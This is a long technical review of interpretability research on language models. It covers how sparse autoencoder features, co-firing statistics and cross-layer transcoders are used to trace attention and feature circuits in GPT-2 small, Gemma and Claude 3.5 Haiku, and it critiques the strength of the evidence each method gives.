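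The features also helped distinguish two heads that had seemed redundant. Heads 1 and 5 of layer 5 are induction heads, which help the model continue repeated text by attending to "B" after "A B … A". The top features of head 1 mostly responded to longer repeats. In random sequences, head 1's average attention to the right token rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 when the repeated stretch grew from one token to two or more, whereas head 5's was already 0.7 with one token. In ordinary text with longer repeats, Kissane and colleagues replaced the earlier of the two matching tokens just before the prediction, so that only the last token still matched. Attention to the right token fell from 0.55 to 0.05 in head 1 but was still 0.43 in head 5.

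### Brackets and a repeated word

In the bracket circuit of Ge and colleagues, the open-bracket feature's share of the "inside square brackets" activation reached 314.2% after a closed inner bracket. This share counts only the value-output path. When a share is this large, the activation is a small difference between large numbers, so a modest error in either could change it a lot.

The query-key path of the main head, head 1 of layer 1, is simple. Ge and colleagues find that the head attends to brackets mainly because a constant bias interacts with the bracket features at earlier tokens. This explains why it attends to brackets whatever the current token is. Its attention to an open bracket is strong just after the bracket and weakens as the text continues, so the bracket's contribution weakens too.

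Explaining the second example requires both sides of the attention score. In "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM", GPT-2 small splits "WebM" into "Web" and "M". At the second "Web", a layer-5 feature predicts that "M" comes next. Along the value-output path, one feature for "M" at its first occurrence contributed 35.0% of this activation. Seven other features, for "M" or any single capital letter, contributed another 33.0%. Most of this influence passed through head 1 of layer 5.

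To explain why the head attended to the first "M", Ge and colleagues ranked the feature pairs that contribute to its attention score. The top pairs matched a "Web" feature at the current token with a "the previous token was Web" feature at the "M". They traced the second feature to head 2 of layer 2, which attends to the previous token because of features that carry positional information. This layer 2 head marks "M" as following "Web", then a later head uses the mark to find "M" and copies it to the current token's position through its value-output path.

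This explains more than a value-output trace alone could, but it may be incomplete. Kissane and colleagues found that head 1 of layer 5 needs a repeat of at least two tokens. The prompt repeats two, "in" and "Web", and their experiment suggests that the head would mostly have stopped attending to "M" if "in" had not been repeated. But the pairs that Ge and colleagues report involve only "Web". The contribution from "in" might be among the smaller pairs, or the "Web" features might already carry it.

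### The two orders of the names

Wang and colleagues had found that in sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", some middle-layer heads detect the repeated name and pass on a signal about its position. This signal steers later heads, called name movers, towards "Mary". The researchers couldn't say what the position signal contained.

Kissane and colleagues ablated the layer-5 attention features one at a time at the second "John". Hundreds of these features fired there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the model's preference for the right name by more than 0.2 logits on average when ablated. All three respond to repeated tokens. Two fire when the earlier copy came just before "and", as in "John and Mary", and the third fires when it came just after, as in "Mary and John". This suggested that the signal encodes whether the repeated name first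 appeared before or after "and".

They tested the idea without SAEs, by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from other prompts. When those prompts had different names and extra text in two places, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", the model kept 93% of its preference for the right name, on a scale where zeroing those outputs counts as 0%. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. This is strong evidence that "and" matters more than the names or their exact positions. Other things may matter too, because the result varied with the word that replaced "and", from 29% for "including" to 68% for "plus", perhaps because the model treats some of these words partly like "and".

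The circuits that Ge and colleagues found independently fit this well for the "John and Mary" order and show how the model uses the signal. The second "John" activates a feature indicating that "and" followed the first "John". At the final "to", another feature uses this information as a query, which matches the feature marking "Mary" as a name after "and". The mechanism differs for the "Mary and John" order, where the query matches the main-person feature. As Ge and colleagues point out, that feature contains no information about the "and" after "Mary", so an important person named even earlier could also match.

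Kissane and colleagues measured the feature pairs for one route in this circuit, from layer 5 through a head in layer 8 to the query of a name mover in layer 9. Over 100 prompts, eight pairs explained 62% of the variance in the scores, while all the entries involving SAE errors explained about 15%. The pairs raised attention to the second name when it was "Mary" and lowered it when it was "John". Wang and colleagues named the layer-8 head and others like it for suppressing attention to the repeated name, but when "Mary" comes second, this head seems partly to boost attention to the correct name. Attention weights add up to 1, so lowering John's score also increases attention to Mary. The suppression is therefore compatible with the matching that Ge and colleagues describe.

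Neither group traced the whole computation on many prompts. Ge and colleagues based their comparison on two sentences. Kissane and colleagues found that their SAEs distorted the task in layer 0 and from layer 7 onwards, so they couldn't follow it from end to end. One reason may be that many of these SAEs' features never fire. The share was 58% in layer 7 and 84% in layer 11, according to *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024).

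Later work without SAEs supports the main finding. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced the circuit for each prompt in the task separately. The circuits in GPT-2 small fell into clusters that depended strongly on the order of the names. The clusters in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, depended instead on smaller differences in wording, so the two mechanisms may be particular to GPT-2 small.

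### Explaining the attention pattern

Pair scores can also describe what a head does across all texts. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) combined the two formulas into rules for GPT-2 small. For example, one layer-0 feature fires on "then" when "If" came earlier. The value-output weight from "If" to this feature is 0.139, and the attention weight for the pair "If" and "then" is 0.132, the highest of the feature's pairs. Both numbers are computed from the model's fixed weights and the dictionaries, so the rule isn't tied to one prompt.

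About 100 such rules described most features well, though they worked less well in later layers. The test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate a feature's 100 strongest examples from 100 random ones on which it was off. The rules also cover suppression. Over a quarter of the first-layer features had a distractor, a token that attracts the head's attention but lowers the feature's activation. Someone who reads only texts on which the feature fires would be unlikely to notice it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the same kind of weights to look for features that attract attention from many others, or that direct their own attention to only a few.

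The clearest experiments on attention patterns come from a larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) wanted to add information about attention patterns to attribution graphs, which had until then taken those patterns as given. They needed to know which heads carried each edge, which is difficult when the two features are several layers apart because the influence can pass through a chain of heads. In GPT-2 small, it can pass through any of 12 heads or skip attention at each layer, so there are 13⁴ = 28,561 possible routes across four layers, not counting the choice of token positions in between.

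They avoided the problem by using residual-stream SAEs at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. An edge can then involve several heads, but never a chain of them. They split the attention part of each edge into one term per head, using the value-output formula multiplied by the downstream activation. This multiplication doesn't change the heads' ranking. For the heads with the largest terms, they listed the feature pairs that contributed to the attention score. The drawback is that connections through the MLPs, which are linear with transcoders, become nonlinear.

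One of their examples shows why the value-output path isn't enough. The model answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The features behind both answers received strong input from similar features on "banana", so the edges didn't clearly explain the difference. But different heads carried the edges. The pair "banana" and "yellow" raised the scores of one group of heads and lowered those of another, while "banana" and "red" did the opposite. When they suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This is causal evidence for the pairs themselves, which the analyses of GPT-2 small mostly lack.

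Listing the pairs behind a score doesn't explain why one token received more attention than the others. Kamath and colleagues can examine the other tokens' scores, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered. Franco and colleagues' method addresses this directly, but its units are not SAE features. It splits each earlier component's output into directions that the head reads, estimates how each piece affects the softmax weight, and removes the most important pieces until the weight falls below a threshold. On the name task in GPT-2 small, it produced graphs with an average of 85 nodes and 154 edges. An earlier version, in Franco and Crovella's *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), used a linear stand-in for the softmax and needed 205 nodes and 639 edges.

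Franco and colleagues report that 63% of the pieces were interpretable, but their test was lenient. A piece passed if a language model judged its description to fit the strongest examples significantly more often than random ones. The method avoids SAE errors because it needs no dictionary.

### Retraining GPT-2 to attend to less

All these methods have to deal with the fact that GPT-2's attention is spread over many heads and tokens. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model instead. They gave each head an on-off gate for every pair of tokens, and the probability that a gate is open depends on the query and key. They then trained the whole of GPT-2 further to

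minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to prediction loss ≤ 3.50

The original model's loss on the same data was 3.48. Training automatically increased the pressure to close gates when the loss was below the limit and reduced it when the loss was above. By the end, 0.22% of the possible connections were active, or fewer than ten per head in a text of 64 tokens.

The retrained model was much easier to trace. On a task that required copying a letter from a repeated string, 9 heads accounted for 90% of its preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Draye and colleagues also trained cross-layer transcoders on both models and compared ten attribution graphs. To measure how much of an edge passed through a head, they recomputed the edge with that head's route blocked and took the difference. The retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs (single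 connections between two tokens within a head) and 3.4 times fewer heads to reach 90% of the attribution. The calculation for one graph took minutes rather than hours because a closed gate contributes exactly zero.

For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the retrained model carried 80% of the connection from the features about size to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Features for "opposite" and "large" shaped the keys of the five heads, and features for quoted text shaped their queries. Kamath and colleagues had found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for "opposite" on the query side helped turn "small" into "large".

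It is less clear what this reveals about the original GPT-2. The two models predict text almost equally well, and Draye and colleagues note that penalising differences between their predictions helps keep the behaviour the same. But, as with transcoders, the two models may reach similar outputs through different steps, and this training rewards the model for finding new steps that use fewer connections. Draye and colleagues say they don't aim to preserve the original circuit.

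On the name task and the greater-than task, the most important heads in the two models overlapped by about 40–50%. The number of heads compared isn't reported, so it's unclear how far this exceeds chance. Two random sets of 20 heads out of 144 would overlap by about 14%, but two sets of 60 would overlap by about 42%. For individual connections between tokens, the overlap was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Some of the original structure therefore remains, but most of the individual connections are different.

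A circuit in the retrained model is good evidence that a network of this size can do the task in that way, but weak evidence that GPT-2 small does. An edge measured in one model can't be assumed to hold in the other. The retrained model may still help researchers choose which heads and feature pairs to examine, provided they then test them by intervening in GPT-2 small. If GPT-2 small really does spread the copying task over 61 heads, retraining removes that property of the original model.

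## Counting which features fire together: thresholds, overlap and logic gates (2024–2025)

Counting takes less computation than any other way of looking for connections that hold across all inputs. In the study that found the six "panic" features, Balcells and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens of varied text. For every pair of features in adjacent layers of Bloom's dictionaries, they measured how strongly the two tended to fire on the same tokens. At 128 tokens per text, this takes about 78,000 runs of the model to cover all 6 billion pairs, whereas an exhaustive ablation search needs 270,336 runs for a single prompt. To avoid storing 3 trillion activations, they updated running totals after each batch of text. They present the resulting graph as correlational.

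### When a feature counts as active

The simplest rule, counting a feature as active whenever its activation is above zero, would include many small activations that look like noise. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small that usually has an activation of about 14.7 at the first token of a text. It also has much smaller activations on many later tokens, which have no clear meaning and may come from interference between overlapping directions.

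An absolute cut-off, such as 1.0 for every feature, would remove some of this noise but treat features unequally. Their maximum activations vary so widely that one feature might never reach the cut-off while another exceeds it almost every time it fires. Absolute cut-offs transfer even less well between models. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) counts a feature as active if its maximum exceeds 0.1 in Pythia-160M, but uses 100 for Apertus-8B. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), raising an absolute cut-off left fewer features to study, but they were easier to interpret.

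Balcells and colleagues used a relative cut-off, counting a feature as active only where it reached at least 20% of its maximum over 17.5 million tokens. The cut-off is therefore 10 for a feature with a maximum of 50, and 1 for a feature with a maximum of 5.

This puts features on a common scale but hides weak activations that may still have effects. The first feature counts as off at an activation of 9. But if the two features' directions have the same length, ablating the first feature at that activation would remove almost twice as much from the residual stream as the second feature ever adds. A later feature could depend on that contribution, and the count would show no connection. The maximum is also a single extreme value, so one unusual token can raise a feature's cut-off for all other tokens.

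### Four measures of firing together

The Pearson correlation needs no cut-off because it uses the activations themselves. For an upstream feature u and a downstream feature d, it is

ρ = average of (fᵤ − f̄ᵤ)(f_d − f̄_d) / (σᵤ σ_d)

where f̄ is a feature's average activation and σ its standard deviation. The result is 1 if one activation is always a fixed positive multiple of the other, plus a constant.

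The other three measures use only whether each feature is on or off. Suppose the upstream feature fires on 100 tokens, the downstream feature fires on 80, and both fire on 72. Then 100 + 80 − 72 = 108 tokens activate at least one of them.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | Tokens with both, divided by tokens with at least one | 72/108 = 0.67 |
| Sufficiency | Tokens with both, divided by tokens with the upstream feature | 72/100 = 0.72 |
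| Necessity | Tokens with both, divided by tokens with the downstream feature | 72/80 = 0.90 |

If the activations in this example were all 0 or 1, the Pearson correlation over 10 million tokens would be about 0.80. "Sufficiency" and "necessity" are only conditional frequencies, although the names sound causal. A necessity of 0.90 means the upstream feature was on for 90% of the tokens where the downstream feature fired, whether or not it contributed to that firing.

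Neither measure corrects for how common a feature is. If an upstream feature is on for 40% of all tokens, its necessity for an unrelated feature will be about 0.4. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counted features that occur in the same document and compared the larger of the two conditional frequencies with a measure that corrects for chance. More pairs had high values on the uncorrected measure, which made it harder to choose a cut-off. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) fitted a statistical model to all features of a dictionary at once to separate pairwise links from the effects of high firing rates and indirect correlations, though those links are still statistical.

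Rare features cause the opposite problem, because a high score may rest on very few tokens. If a downstream feature fired 10 times and the upstream feature was on each time, the necessity is 1.0. But even if those 10 tokens were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 74%. Balcells and colleagues warn that correlations based on fewer than about 10 joint firings might be spurious. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs had no more than 10 joint firings in 2 million tokens, and 86% still did in 10 million.

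They also computed the correlations on 100 million tokens, and the average absolute difference was 0.00019. This is weak evidence that the high correlations are stable. Most pairs have a correlation close to zero on any sample, so the average would stay tiny even if the few high correlations changed a lot.

### Features that continue, appear and disappear

The high share of features with no counterpart in the next layer depends on the correlation cut-off of 0.95, which Balcells and colleagues chose by binary search. They started at 0.5, drew random pairs of features with correlations near that value, and showed a person the labels GPT-3.5 wrote for the two features. They raised the cut-off if the labels seemed to mean different things and lowered it if they seemed equivalent. The search settled at about 0.95.

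Wrong or vague labels could have pushed this value too high. One pair of features with a correlation of 0.976 is labelled "proper nouns of people's names" and "the name 'Don' in various contexts". A person who saw only these labels would probably judge the features to be different, even though they fire almost identically. If the cut-off is too high, features that have changed only slightly seem to disappear. Cho and colleagues used a much looser criterion to get their figure of 60–70% persisting. The two results are compatible because the number of features that continue depends on the criterion.

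Some of the apparent change may also come from training the dictionaries separately. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) trained several dictionaries on GPT-2 small with different random seeds and compared them. For ReLU autoencoders, the type Bloom used, agreement in one setting was 0.86 on one score and 0.91 on another. Other types scored as low as 0.64. So even two dictionaries of the same layer do not match completely. Applying the 0.95 test to two such dictionaries would show how many features "disappear" because of separate training alone, which would give a baseline for the count between layers.

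### Did the missing features hide in the error?

A dictionary that lacks a feature can reconstruct the model's activity less accurately where that feature fires. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features. The larger one had a feature for "make sure" that the smaller one lacked, and the smaller one's reconstruction was considerably worse where that feature fired. The pattern was similar on average across 657 features in the larger dictionary that had no close counterpart in the smaller one.

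Balcells and colleagues tested whether features that seemed to disappear between layers were still present in the next layer's SAE error. They took features whose necessity was below 0.4 for every feature in the next layer, computed the error on tokens where these features fired, and projected it onto each missing feature's direction. The projection did not grow with the feature's activation, as it should have if the direction were still in the residual stream but absent from the SAE's reconstruction.

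This rules out one explanation but doesn't show that the information is gone. Suppose a feature for one word fires on 10 tokens, and a broader feature in the next layer fires on those 10 and 90 others. The sufficiency is 1.0 but the necessity is only 0.1, so the first feature counts as missing even though the second fires whenever it does. If a missing feature has merged or split, the next dictionary could reconstruct the old direction by combining several new features, leaving no trace of it in the error. Projecting both the error and the whole stream onto the old direction would help distinguish these cases from real erasure.

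### AND and OR

When necessity or sufficiency is close to 1, it resembles a logical implication. Balcells and colleagues therefore looked for downstream features with exactly two upstream features that scored very high on one of these measures, at least 0.999 in their examples. They described the groups with high necessity as resembling AND gates and those with high sufficiency as resembling OR gates.

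| Type | Labels of the two upstream features, shortened | Downstream feature |
|---|---|---|
| AND-like | Places in the Baltic region; place names, especially Estonian | Estonia |
| AND-like | Animals, specifically sheep; the word "Lamb" | Lamb |
| OR-like | Organisations with "Life" in their name; MetLife Stadium and Half-Life | "Life" |
| OR-like | Current status or ongoing actions; current states | "Currently" |

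A downstream feature D acts as an AND gate for upstream features A and B if it fires only when both are on and fires whenever both are on. High necessity supports only the first condition. If both necessities are 0.99, A and B are both on for at least 98% of the tokens where D fires, but D may still be off on many other tokens where both are on. Suppose A and B fire together on 500 tokens, and D fires on 50 of those and nowhere else. Both necessities are 1.0, yet D fires on only 10% of the tokens where A and B are both on. The pairwise measures don't include this percentage, so finding it would take a separate count of all three features.

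The Estonia feature may need only one input. If the second upstream feature already detects Estonia, the first could be on just because Estonia is a Baltic country. The evidence for the OR-like groups is similarly incomplete. High sufficiency means that A and B each imply D, but D might also fire on many tokens where both are off. For instance, the "Life" feature could respond to ordinary uses of the word that neither upstream feature detects.

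Interventions can test for gates more directly. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains why this takes two kinds of experiment, one that removes features and one that restores them. If D needs both A and B (an AND gate), removing either one switches D off, but restoring only one in a run where both are missing does nothing. If either one is enough (an OR gate), removing only one does nothing, but restoring one in a run where both are missing brings D back.

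In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small, instead of SAE features. They classified an edge as part of an AND gate if only the removal experiments found it, an OR gate if only the restoration experiments did, and as additive if both did. They then removed one or two edges into the same component on the Mary-and-John task. Removing two AND edges changed the output about as much as removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect, and removing two additive edges had a clearly larger effect than removing one.

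The inputs to OR gates almost always had the same function, while the inputs to AND gates usually had different functions. The classification depends on the two searches keeping about the same number of edges, because a removal search that keeps many more can make additive edges look like parts of AND gates. Running both kinds of experiment on the Estonia features would show whether they form a gate, which the firing counts can't.

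### Communities of features

Balcells and colleagues also looked for larger groups in the graph. They set all scores below 0.1 to zero and applied the Louvain and Leiden algorithms, which search for groups whose members are more connected to each other than expected by chance. Many groups were chains of continuing features, with one feature per layer. Others contained several related features in the same layer.

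In some groups, features seem to become more specific in later layers. A layer-2 feature responds to "evidence" in court cases, science and economics, while a layer-4 feature in the same group responds mainly to evidence in court. Necessity is good at finding such pairs because the general feature is on whenever the specific one fires, though it often fires without the specific one too. But the measure doesn't show how the model narrows the meaning, and Balcells and colleagues say they have no theory of how this happens.

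The groups depend on several choices, including the measure, the cut-off and the algorithm. One group combined the names "Allen" and "Adams", which have little in common beyond being names. The groups also depend on the dictionary. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied which features of a single dictionary fire together and found that most were independent, but a small fraction formed clusters, which became smaller as the dictionary grew. A group may therefore reflect how finely the dictionary divides the model's activity as well as how the model works.

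### Comparing the scores with ablation

To test whether high scores indicate causal influence, Balcells and colleagues ablated the upstream features in a sample of feature pairs. For each measure, they divided the range of scores into ten equal bins. They drew 10 random feature pairs from each bin for each of the 11 pairs of adjacent layers, giving up to 1,100 feature pairs per measure. For each feature pair, they set the upstream activation to zero, kept the SAE error in place as Udell had done, and recorded the absolute value of the average change in the downstream feature.

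The mean effect rose with the score for all four measures, but the relationship was weak, and weakest for Jaccard overlap. Balcells and colleagues conclude that the scores are "at least weak indicators" of causal effect. Jaccard may have done worst because it gives low scores to pairs of a general and a specific feature. If the upstream feature fires on 1,000 tokens and the downstream feature on 50, the overlap is at most 0.05, even if the downstream feature depends entirely on the upstream one.

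Persistence probably explains part of the effect at high scores, since many of the most strongly correlated pairs are continuing features. The test also measured effects in raw activation units, which gives more weight to features with large activations. Because it ablated one feature at a time, it would miss an upstream feature if another feature can fill the same role.

The sample also can't show how many causal connections have low scores. Nearly all of the 6 billion pairs score close to zero. If one in 10,000 of them had a strong effect, there would be about 600,000 such connections, but a sample of 110 pairs from the lowest bin would probably contain none. Suppression is a likely source of strong connections with low scores, because a feature that completely switches another off never fires with it.

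A separate result from Pythia-70M also suggests that joint activity is a poor guide to how sensitive one feature is to another. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared the activations of an input feature and an output feature with the slope between them, and found correlations mostly around 0.1 on a sample of 10,000 tokens.

### Matching features by direction alone

An alternative that needs no text is to compare the directions of two features by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal:

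cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = dᵢ·dⱼ / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

Balcells and colleagues tried this briefly on GPT-2 small and dropped it after unpromising early results. It worked better on other models. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models by finding the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total difference in weights. The dictionaries for Gemma 2 learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, and rescaling the weights by these thresholds improved the matches. However, when a language model compared the labels of matched features, it rated almost none in roughly the first ten layers as having the same meaning.

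In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) dropped the one-to-one requirement. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and repeated part of the analysis on a Llama model. For each feature in the residual stream after a layer, they found the feature with the most similar direction in the stream before that layer, in the MLP's output and in the attention output. A close match only in the earlier stream suggests that the layer passed the feature on, while a close match only in the MLP or attention output suggests that the layer created it. Correlating successive residual streams can't make this distinction.

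They tested the matches causally at layers 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B, using 13,106 active features. They removed a target feature's closest match from the model's activity at that token and checked whether the target switched off. It did so far more often than when they removed a random one of the five closest candidates, so the ranking contains causal information. In most cases, though, the target switched off only after they removed all its matched predecessors, and sometimes it stayed on even then. They also weakened matched features across several layers while the model wrote about physics. This suppressed the topic better than weakening only the starting features, but it doesn't test any single connection.

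Two features with similar directions don't necessarily fire together. Bal points out that a dictionary can contain the right decoder direction even though the matching encoder entry almost never activates. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* measured the cosine between each feature's encoder and decoder vectors. The average was about 0.8 in Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and well below 0.8 in Llama-3.1-8B. Persistence depends on the earlier feature's decoder and the later feature's encoder, so comparing those two should predict ablation effects better than comparing two decoders.

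### Shortlists, duplicates and wrong labels

Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, tested shortlists of both kinds by ablation in Pythia-160M. They looked for groups of three in which a feature s in the stream after layer 7 and a feature u in layer 8's MLP output jointly predict a feature t in the stream after layer 8. Their score compares t's average activation under different conditions:

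(average with s and u − average with s − average with u + overall average) / standard deviation of t

Suppose t averages 4.0 when s and u are both on, 0.5 when s is on, 0.6 when u is on, and 0.1 overall. The numerator is then 3.0. If t averaged only 1.0 with both on, the numerator would be zero, because the separate increases of 0.4 with s and 0.5 with u would account for the full rise from 0.1. The score therefore measures joint effects that pairwise measures can't capture.

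They kept 262,735 of 199 million candidate triples and removed u's contribution in each. In 14.5% of them, t changed by at least two standard deviations. This threshold may be lenient. If the standard deviation covers all tokens, a feature that fires at 5 on one token in 1,000 would pass if that activation changed by about 6%. The test also doesn't establish that s and u act jointly, which would require comparing the effect of removing u when s is on with the effect when s is off.

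Selecting triples by similar directions gave a more accurate but much less complete shortlist. Of the triples where the directions of u and t had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% passed. But in 88.0% of the triples that passed, neither s nor u had a cosine that high with t. In a smaller test on Gemma-3-4B, this figure was 53.6%. The 88.0% covers only connections that the joint-activity score had already shortlisted, so it doesn't measure how many connections the score missed.

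A shortlist of edges can be useful even if many of them are wrong. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) linked features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B if their correlation across the tokens of one prompt exceeded 0.9. They discarded features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text and examined the connected groups that remained. Switching off the group for China and amplifying the one for Nigeria could make the model answer "Abuja" to a question about China's capital. Such swaps succeeded in 96% of cases for countries, 75% for words in translation tasks and 48% for verbs.

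These results are strong causal evidence about the groups, but they don't validate the links. On a short prompt, any two features that fire only on the same single token have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever their relationship. Deng and colleagues also changed whole groups at once, so they didn't test the individual links, and neither did Udell's tests of his chains.

Co-firing is more reliable for finding duplicates and label errors, where causation doesn't matter. Balcells and colleagues note that continuing features take up entries in successive dictionaries without adding new information. When two such features have very different labels, at least one label is probably wrong. For example, a layer-0 feature labelled "padding or cushioning" correlates at 0.99 with a layer-1 feature labelled "objects with flat surfaces". The texts that activate the first feature show that it simply responds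 to the words "pad" and "pads".

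## Cross-layer transcoders and the search for fewer, more stable connections (2025–2026)

Co-firing counts show that many features in one layer of GPT-2 small continue almost unchanged in the next. These copies lengthen circuits without explaining anything new. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) dealt with them by training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The team, at Anthropic, used an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Others soon trained CLTs on GPT-2 small.

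### One feature for several layers

The encoder works like that of an ordinary transcoder. If xₗ is the residual stream entering the MLP of layer l, the activations at that layer are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

JumpReLU keeps any number above a learned threshold and replaces the rest with zero. The decoder is different, because the estimate of each MLP's output adds up contributions from that layer's features and those of all earlier layers:

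ŷₗ = Σ D(k→l) aₖ, summed over layers k = 0 to l

In GPT-2 small, a layer-0 feature therefore has 12 decoder vectors and a layer-11 feature has one. Training minimises

Σₗ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

where yₗ is the MLP's true output and dᵢ is all of feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a feature that is already strongly active costs little more if it becomes stronger. This should reduce the shrinkage that the simpler penalty causes in SAEs.

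Ameisen and colleagues suggest why models produce so many copies. In GPT-2 and several other model families, the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. Layer normalisation scales the stream back down, which shrinks whatever an early layer wrote. To keep a piece of information readable, the model has to keep amplifying it. Single-layer transcoders need a separate feature for each round of amplification, but a CLT can describe all the rounds with one feature.

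On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaced it with features in layer 1. In two example graphs for one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with single-layer transcoders. A shorter path also has fewer features that could be missing, and a missing feature prevents tracing further back.

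### The full and the local replacement model

The full replacement model uses the CLT's estimates in place of all the MLP outputs. Its attention heads run as usual, but each layer receives slightly wrong inputs, and the errors build up. With 10 million features, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original 18-layer model's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which made matching harder. Barez and colleagues still cite a match of about 50% in their 2026 survey.

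A model whose predictions differ from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular prediction. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values from the original model's run. At every layer and token, they add back the error, which is the difference between the MLP's true output and the CLT's estimate.

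The local model reproduces every activation and logit exactly because it adds back the CLT's errors. Even an untrained CLT would match this way, so the match is not evidence that the CLT is good. The match also holds only as long as nobody changes anything. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and can differ from it elsewhere.

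### Building and pruning a graph

An attribution graph has a node for each active feature at each token, as well as nodes for the token embeddings, the errors and the likely next tokens. The edge from a feature s in layer k to a feature t in layer m is

edge(s→t) = aₛ · Σ dₛₗ · Jₗ eₜ, summed over layers l = k to m − 1

Here dₛₗ is the vector that s writes to layer l, and eₜ is the encoder vector of t. The matrix Jₗ accounts for every route between them through the residual stream and the attention heads, with attention held fixed.

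Suppose s is in layer 2 with activation 3, t is in layer 5 at the same token, and no attention head is involved. If the vectors that s writes to layers 2, 3 and 4 have dot products of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with eₜ, the edge is 3 × (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 1.8. A single-layer transcoder feature that wrote only the first vector would have an edge of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and the other 0.9 would have to come from its copies in layers 3 and 4.

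The edges into a feature add up to the input of its threshold function. One backward pass, with the gradient blocked at the MLPs, computes all of these edges. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune them by total influence:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the sum for all edges into the same node. Call the resulting matrix A.
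2. Add up paths of every length: B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.
3. Score each node by its influence on the likely next tokens, weighted by their probabilities.
4. Keep the highest-scoring nodes until they account for about 80% of the total, then the strongest remaining edges until they account for about 98%.

For example, suppose an output token receives +3 from node u and −1 from node v, and v receives equal input from u and a token embedding. Node u has a direct influence of 0.75 and an indirect influence through v of 0.125 (half of v's 0.25), for a total of 0.875.

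Using absolute values keeps features that suppress the output, which the searches by Dunefsky and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues tended to drop. But two routes with opposite signs both count as influence even if they cancel, so removing a node with a high score might not change the answer.

Two scores measure how much of a graph the errors take up. Completeness is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that traces all the way back to the tokens. In another example pair, the CLT scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while single-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. Pruning lowers both scores because the removed nodes count as errors. For one acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a threshold of 95%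 left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87.

### Checking the graph against the original model

To test a graph, Ameisen and colleagues multiply a feature's activation by some factor, often −1, and calculate how this changes the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers. They then fix those outputs at their new values and run the original model's later layers normally, except that the attention patterns remain frozen. Adding the feature's decoder vectors layer by layer could count its effect twice, because the MLP in layer 3 may already respond to the feature's output in layer 2.

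Across 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and compared the changes in later features with the influence the graph had assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, much stronger than the weak relationship Balcells and colleagues found for co-firing scores, although the tests used different models and designs.

However, part of this agreement follows from the method itself. The intervention adds or removes the source's decoder vectors, and the target reads them through a fixed encoder vector, so the test will nearly always confirm a direct edge. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the informative part is the knock-on effects, such as whether suppressing A also lowers C when A excites B and B excites C. The correlation of 0.72 mixes direct and knock-on effects, so it probably overstates how well the graphs predict the knock-on ones.

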